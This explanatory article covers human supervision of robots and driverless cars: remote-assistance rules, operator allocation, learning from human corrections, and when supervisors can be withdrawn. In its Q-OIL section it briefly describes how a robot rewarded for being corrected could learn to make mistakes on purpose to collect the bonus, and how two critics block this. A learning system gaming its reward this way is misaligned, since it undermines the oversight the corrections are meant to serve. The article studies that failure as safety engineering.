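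The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits after allegations that the company misrepresented the crash by not showing officials the dragging. Cruise never regained permission to run driverless cars in California, and General Motors later stopped funding the robotaxi service. Under its new rules, the DMV can order a smaller fleet, shorter hours or a smaller operating area without withdrawing the whole permit.

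### Sharing people among robots

Robots in warehouses and homes can often wait for help more safely than a car in traffic, so an operator has more freedom to choose which to help first. When 1X began taking orders for its household robot Neo in 2025, it offered to have its staff operate Neo remotely for chores the robot had not yet learned.

Answering requests in order of arrival is seldom best. When losses rise steadily with time, the operator can keep the total lowest by dividing each robot's loss per minute by the minutes of help it needs, and starting with the highest result. Suppose one warehouse robot is blocking an aisle, a loss of 6 units a minute, and needs three minutes of help. Another is standing idle, a loss of 1 unit a minute, and needs 15 seconds. Helping the blocking robot first loses $3 \times 6 + 3.25 \times 1 = 21.25$ units, while helping the idle one first loses $0.25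 \times 1 + 3.25 \times 6 = 19.75$. A robot that may soon fall or hurt someone should go first, whatever its result.

In *Fleet-DAgger* (2022), Hoque and colleagues studied a related problem where robots also learn from the help they receive. At every step, the algorithm gives each robot a priority and assigns the available people to the highest-priority robots. In their preferred version, robots that have already broken a safety or operating limit come first, then those in unfamiliar states, then those at high risk of failing. In simulations of 100 robots, this version earned up to 8.8 times as much reward per unit of human effort as the other allocation rules they tested.

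That comparison shows how much allocation can matter, but if 100 robots need help at once and there are ten supervisors, 90 will have to wait however well the algorithm ranks them. A follow-up, *IIFL* (Datta, Hoque and colleagues, 2023), addresses another problem with a shared pool of supervisors, who may do the same task in different ways and so give the robots conflicting examples.

### What the law requires

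The European Union's 2022 regulation on approving fully automated vehicles allows a "remote intervention operator" to help a vehicle from a distance but not to drive it. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 allows the government to license operators of vehicles that travel with nobody in charge on board, and leaves the details of the operators' duties to later regulations. The United States had no federal standards for remote assistance when Markey's office published its report in March 2026.

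California has more detailed requirements, which the DMV adopted in April 2026. Before testing or deploying vehicles without a driver, a company must submit a safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that they are acceptably safe. Under California DMV's *Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, the safety case has to describe:

- what triggers a request for remote assistance, and the response times
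- what information the remote person receives, and how it helps them understand the scene
- the average and maximum signal delays, and how the company tested that the system copes with them
- how the company trains its remote staff.

The emergency provisions took effect on 1 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Autonomous vehicle regulations establishing oversight and enforcement requirements* (2026). Companies must run a telephone line on which emergency workers can reach a person within 30 seconds. Someone working remotely must be able to immobilise a vehicle, and emergency officials must be able to move it or have it moved. When officials send a message closing off an area, the company must direct its fleet to leave or avoid that area.

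Companies must also report each time a driverless vehicle stops in a traffic lane and cannot continue until someone retrieves or drives it. They must state how long it was stopped, whether it blocked an emergency vehicle and whether other vehicles from the same company were immobilised at the same time. These reports will reveal some simultaneous failures, but they leave out a car that waits ten minutes for a remote answer and then drives on. More than 96% of Waymo's long stops during the power cut would not count under this rule, so anyone judging whether a company has enough remote staff will also need its records of how long vehicles wait for an answer.

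## Using interventions to improve the machine and reduce supervision

Each request for help and each takeover shows engineers something the machine does badly. They can train on the record of it, so that the same problem needs a person less often. The usual loop has four steps:

1. The policy runs on the real machine while a person watches, ready to take over.
2. The system records the sensor readings, the action the policy proposed, who had control and what the person did.
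3. Engineers retrain the policy, or train an addition to it, on these records.
4. They test the new version and run it under supervision again.

DAgger's expert has to label every state the student reaches, whereas the person in this loop acts only during takeovers. This takes much less work but produces data that is harder to interpret.

A takeover is good evidence that the person didn't want what the machine was doing, but weaker evidence of what it should have done instead. Corrections in the *Q-OIL* pilot study were often poor, and even a competent correction may not fit what the policy has already learned. For example, the person might grasp an object from the left when the policy has partly learned to grasp it from the right, and a policy that imitates both may do neither well. Pressing a stop button gives even less information because it doesn't show a better action.

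### Correcting a policy trained in simulation

*TRANSIC* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) was an early direct test of this loop on sim-to-real transfer. The researchers trained policies in simulation for four steps of assembling a small table, then ran them on a real robot arm. Before each action, the system prompted an operator to choose whether to intervene and steer the arm by hand. The researchers collected 1,043 corrections over 227 runs.

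They left the simulation policy unchanged and trained a second network to predict the correction, which is the difference between the robot's joint positions before and after the person's action. A gate $g$, which is 0 or 1, decides whether to apply it:

$$a = a_{\text{sim}} + g\,a_{\text{correction}}$$

The operator intervened at only about a fifth of the steps, so a network trained on every step would mostly learn to make no correction. The robot screwed in a table leg in 85% of trials with the gate and in 55% without it.

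The table compares TRANSIC with IWR, an earlier method that retrains the policy itself and gives the corrections extra weight. Each success rate comes from 20 real trials.

| Task | Corrections | Simulation policy | TRANSIC | IWR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push the tabletop into a corner | 62 | 35% | 100% | 65% |
| Pick up a leg | 434 | 60% | 95% | 40% |
| Insert the leg | 489 | 5% | 45% | 40% |
| Screw it in | 58 | 35% | 85% | 40% |

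Average success rose from 34% to 81% with TRANSIC and to 46% with IWR. At picking up a leg, IWR did no better than the original policy when it used a quarter of the corrections, and did worse when it used all of them. The drop from 12 successes to 8 could be chance, but Jiang and colleagues think retraining erased some of what the policy had learned in simulation.

They also created five reality gaps on purpose. They added noise to the robot's 3D vision, made its joints stop short of their targets, fitted shorter fingers, put high-friction tape on the tabletop and replaced the table leg with a light bulb. TRANSIC averaged 77% across the five and IWR 18%. The operator only had to know how to do the task, not which part of the simulator was wrong. But the policy trained in simulation has to be reasonably good already, and few supervisors will have a machine that waits for their decision before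 every action.

### Learning from when people do not step in

The stretches when nobody intervenes also contain information. Korkmaz and Bıyık (2025), in *MILE*, model the decision to step in as a comparison between what the person would do and what they expect the robot to do:

$$P(\text{intervene}) = \Phi\big(Q_{\text{person}} - Q_{\text{expected}} - c\big)$$

$Q_{\text{person}}$ is the value of the action the person would take, $Q_{\text{expected}}$ is the average value of what they expect from the robot, and $c$ is the effort of intervening. $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns the result into a probability. If the person's action is worth 2 units more than what they expect from the robot and the effort is 1, the probability that they intervene is $\Phi(1)$, or 84%. If the controls are awkward and the effort is 3, the probability falls to $\Phi(-1)$, or 16%, even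 though the robot performs no better.

Training adjusts two networks together, one for the policy and one for the person's expectations, so that the formula matches when people took over and the policy matches what they did. In one test, a real robot arm had to put an eight-sided block through a matching hole. The initial policy, trained on 120 human demonstrations, could not do it. After four rounds of three supervised runs each, it succeeded 80% of the time, while the other methods hardly improved. In a study with ten people, the model predicted interventions better than an ordinary neural network.

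The model uses only the current moment, whereas people in the Q-OIL pilot study responded to a lack of progress over several steps. Korkmaz and Bıyık also assume that people can accurately predict what the robot will do. A more serious problem for deployed machines is that a supervisor's silence indicates approval only if the supervisor is watching. In the Tempe crash, a method like this would have labeled the driving as acceptable even while the operator was looking down. Engineers who learn from silence should therefore record where the supervisor is looking and discard data from periods when the supervisor looks away.

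### Rewarding the correction but not the mistake

The Q-OIL learning method treats human corrections as suggestions to explore, without assuming they are right. It adds a bonus $b$ to the reward for each step under human control, which encourages the policy to try similar actions. If those actions don't lead to success, the ordinary task reward eventually outweighs the bonus.

A simple bonus for each correction would backfire because the robot could learn to make mistakes in order to be corrected. Reinforcement learning values an action partly by what follows it, so the bonus would also raise the value of the mistake that led to the correction. With a bonus of 0.5 and a discount of 0.99, the mistake just before the takeover could gain up to 0.495, and an action ten steps earlier up to 0.45. By comparison, a reward of 1 for finishing the task 100 steps later is worth only 0.37.

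Q-OIL prevents this by learning two value estimates, called critics. Their training targets are

$$y_{\text{task}} = r + \gamma\,Q_{\text{task}}(s',a'), \qquad y_{\text{opt}} = r + b + \gamma\,Q_{\text{task}}(s',a')$$

where $r$ is the task reward, $s'$ the next state and $a'$ the policy's next action, and $b$ is zero unless a person has control. The policy learns from the optimistic critic, $Q_{\text{opt}}$. Both critics take the value of the next state from the task critic, which never includes the bonus, so the bonus cannot pass back to earlier steps. In simulated tasks, performance was stable for bonuses from 0.01 to 0.5, but with a single critic it got worse as the bonus grew. The bonus also matters less as people intervene less often.

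Q-OIL outperformed the comparison methods on simulated tasks, both with a simulated supervisor and with four real people. On three tasks with a real arm, all supervised by one person, its success rates were 10 to 50% higher and it needed almost 30% less human effort. These policies learned on the robot itself, so the results measure how well the method uses corrections but not how well it repairs a policy trained in simulation.

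Another experiment started from a large pretrained policy for a two-armed robot. The comparison method was the same as Q-OIL but with the bonus set to zero, so the difference in results comes from the bonus.

| | Without bonus | With bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Bottle into a backpack's side pocket, 30 trials | 0% | 50% |
| Steps under human control in training | 25.2% | 18.1% |
| Pouring coffee beans from a test tube, 10 trials | 30% | 70% |
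| Steps under human control in training | 23.8% | 10.7% |

When the simulated supervisor was perfect, methods that simply copied the corrections were competitive. Q-OIL's advantage grew as the corrections got worse.

### Improving large pretrained policies

Corrections work best alongside the machine's own practice. *π∗0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) combines the two to improve a general-purpose vision-language-action model. A separate network estimates how many steps remain until success, and the system uses this estimate to label each recorded action as good or bad. It labels every human correction as good. The policy trains on all the data with these labels, then runs with the label set to "good".

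The robot completed more than twice as many tasks an hour when making espresso and folding varied laundry, and its failure rate roughly halved. Amin and colleagues say corrections alone are unlikely to fix everything, because taking over is disruptive and even experts can't correct subtle faults such as slowness. In a stricter shirt-folding test, the policy reached 97% success after 1,200 practice attempts with no corrections.

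Progress was uneven in box assembly. Each round of training added 600 unaided attempts and 360 with interventions, but the number of boxes completed per hour fell after the first round and doubled only after the second. Each round restarted from the original pretrained model because repeatedly retraining the latest version could make it drift.

People may correct some parts of a robot's movement consistently and others erratically. In tests reported in *BEE* (Zhao, Yan and colleagues, 2026), corrections to some of an arm's joints varied three times as much as corrections to others. The method keeps the policy close to the human correction where people agree and lets it follow the task reward where they don't. With about 20 recorded correction episodes per task and 25 to 70 more episodes of practice, average success on four tasks rose from 38.8% to 91.2%. For two of the tasks, the figures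 cover only the most delicate phase.

### Which causes corrections can repair

Corrections are most useful when the training data was too limited, because they come from situations the machine meets in the real world, especially those it handles badly. They can also compensate for simulator errors, as TRANSIC did for the taped tabletop, but only in the places and conditions where somebody made corrections. The simulator's errors remain, so the next policy trained in it will probably need the same corrections. Engineers can avoid repeating the work by also using the recordings to fit the simulator.

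Corrections do little for a policy that is too small, because it may improve in one situation only by getting worse in another. The extra network in TRANSIC adds some capacity, but the study did not vary the size of the original policy, so it does not show how much the added capacity helps.

Training on interventions can't supply information that the machine's sensors lack. At a blind junction, a supervisor might sometimes move a delivery robot forward and sometimes hold it back, even though its camera shows the same hedge each time. Engineers can look for such contradictions in their takeover data. Some will come from supervisors' different habits, but a cluster at one location suggests that the machine needs another sensor or a different route.

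### Why a falling intervention rate can mislead

Operators naturally want to reduce supervision as interventions become rarer. But the rate depends on the supervisor, the alarms and the routes as well as on the policy. An invented example shows how little the total reveals. Here a dangerous error is one that will cause a collision unless somebody steps in. Over 100,000 km, a fleet makes 20 such errors. Supervisors catch 18 of them, and also step in 182 times when nothing would have happened. The intervention rate then halves, for one of four reasons:

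| Per 100,000 km | Interventions | Needed | Not needed | Dangerous errors | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 200 | 18 | 182 | 20 | 2 |
| Higher alarm threshold | 100 | 18 | 82 | 20 | 2 |
| Better policy | 100 | 9 | 91 | 10 | 1 |
| Easier routes | 100 | 9 | 91 | 10 | 1 |
| Less attentive supervisors | 100 | 9 | 91 | 20 | 11 |

With the higher alarm threshold, interventions fall from one per 500 km to one per 1,000 km, but there is still one dangerous error every 5,000 km and one collision every 50,000 km. The supervisors have less work, but the machine is no safer to leave alone. Without them, the fleet would have 20 collisions instead of two. This is the favourable case, since a higher threshold will usually suppress some real alarms too.

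A better policy, easier routes and less attentive supervisors all produce the same numbers of needed and unneeded interventions. With easier routes, the fleet has moved half its driving to roads where it makes no errors, and its record on the original roads has not improved. Counting interventions separately for each type of road would reveal this.

Inattention is harder to detect because collisions are the only visible difference between attentive and inattentive supervisors. Over 10,000 km, the inattentive supervisors would have 1.1 collisions on average, with a one-in-three chance of none. Reviewing recordings of uneventful driving can reveal missed errors, but 10,000 km driven at 25 km/h takes 400 hours to watch. It is more practical to monitor supervisors' attention directly and to count near misses, which are more common than collisions.

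### Withdrawing a supervisor and bringing one back

The following checks are inferences from the evidence on transfer, alarms and supervision, and none of these studies tested them as a set of rules. Before withdrawing a person, an operator should be able to show that:

- the evidence comes from the same software, hardware and conditions in which the machine will run alone
- reviewers have judged what would have happened without each intervention, and the upper limit on dangerous errors is acceptable
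- the supervisors were attentive when they did not intervene
- the machine can reach a safe state by itself wherever it might need to, including when its alarm fails or nobody answers
- enough remote staff are available for a day when many machines need help at once.

Showing that the fleet meets the limit on dangerous errors usually takes the longest. If the operator will accept at most one dangerous error per 100,000 km, the fleet needs to drive about 300,000 km without one to show with 95% confidence that it meets the limit.

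Supervision can then decrease in stages. For example, a car might run without a safety driver on one set of daytime routes but still have one at night and in rain. A car without a safety driver no longer produces corrections to learn from, so it makes sense to keep some supervised vehicles in each area to provide new training data and early warning of changes.

A person should supervise a policy again after it is retrained, even if the retraining was meant to improve it. Zhao and colleagues tested a rival method, RLT, on plugging in a phone charger. With the same amount of practice as their own method, RLT reduced success from 90% to 58%, and it needed about three times that much practice to reach 97%. Improving a policy on one task can also make it worse at others. When Josifovski and colleagues adapted an arm to one target at a time without protecting what it had learned in simulation,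 it did worse on the other targets. A new version therefore needs tests on the old tasks and sites as well as on the problem it was meant to fix.

People also need time to learn how the new version behaves. If they step in when they expect the machine to do badly, as MILE assumes, their expectations will be based on the old version. Showing them recordings of the new version, including its failures, should help.

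People need to supervise closely again when the machine gets new hardware or moves to a new city. Even a new camera position may change every image the policy receives. Close supervision should also resume, at least in the affected conditions, during the first winter, when parts are worn, or when near misses suddenly increase. It should resume after a change to the alarm threshold too, because the earlier record no longer shows which problems the machine will report.

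The operator has to arrange in advance for supervisors to return. Former supervisors lose their skills and find other work, so an operator that dismisses all of them after a good year may have nobody ready to supervise when it replaces a sensor.
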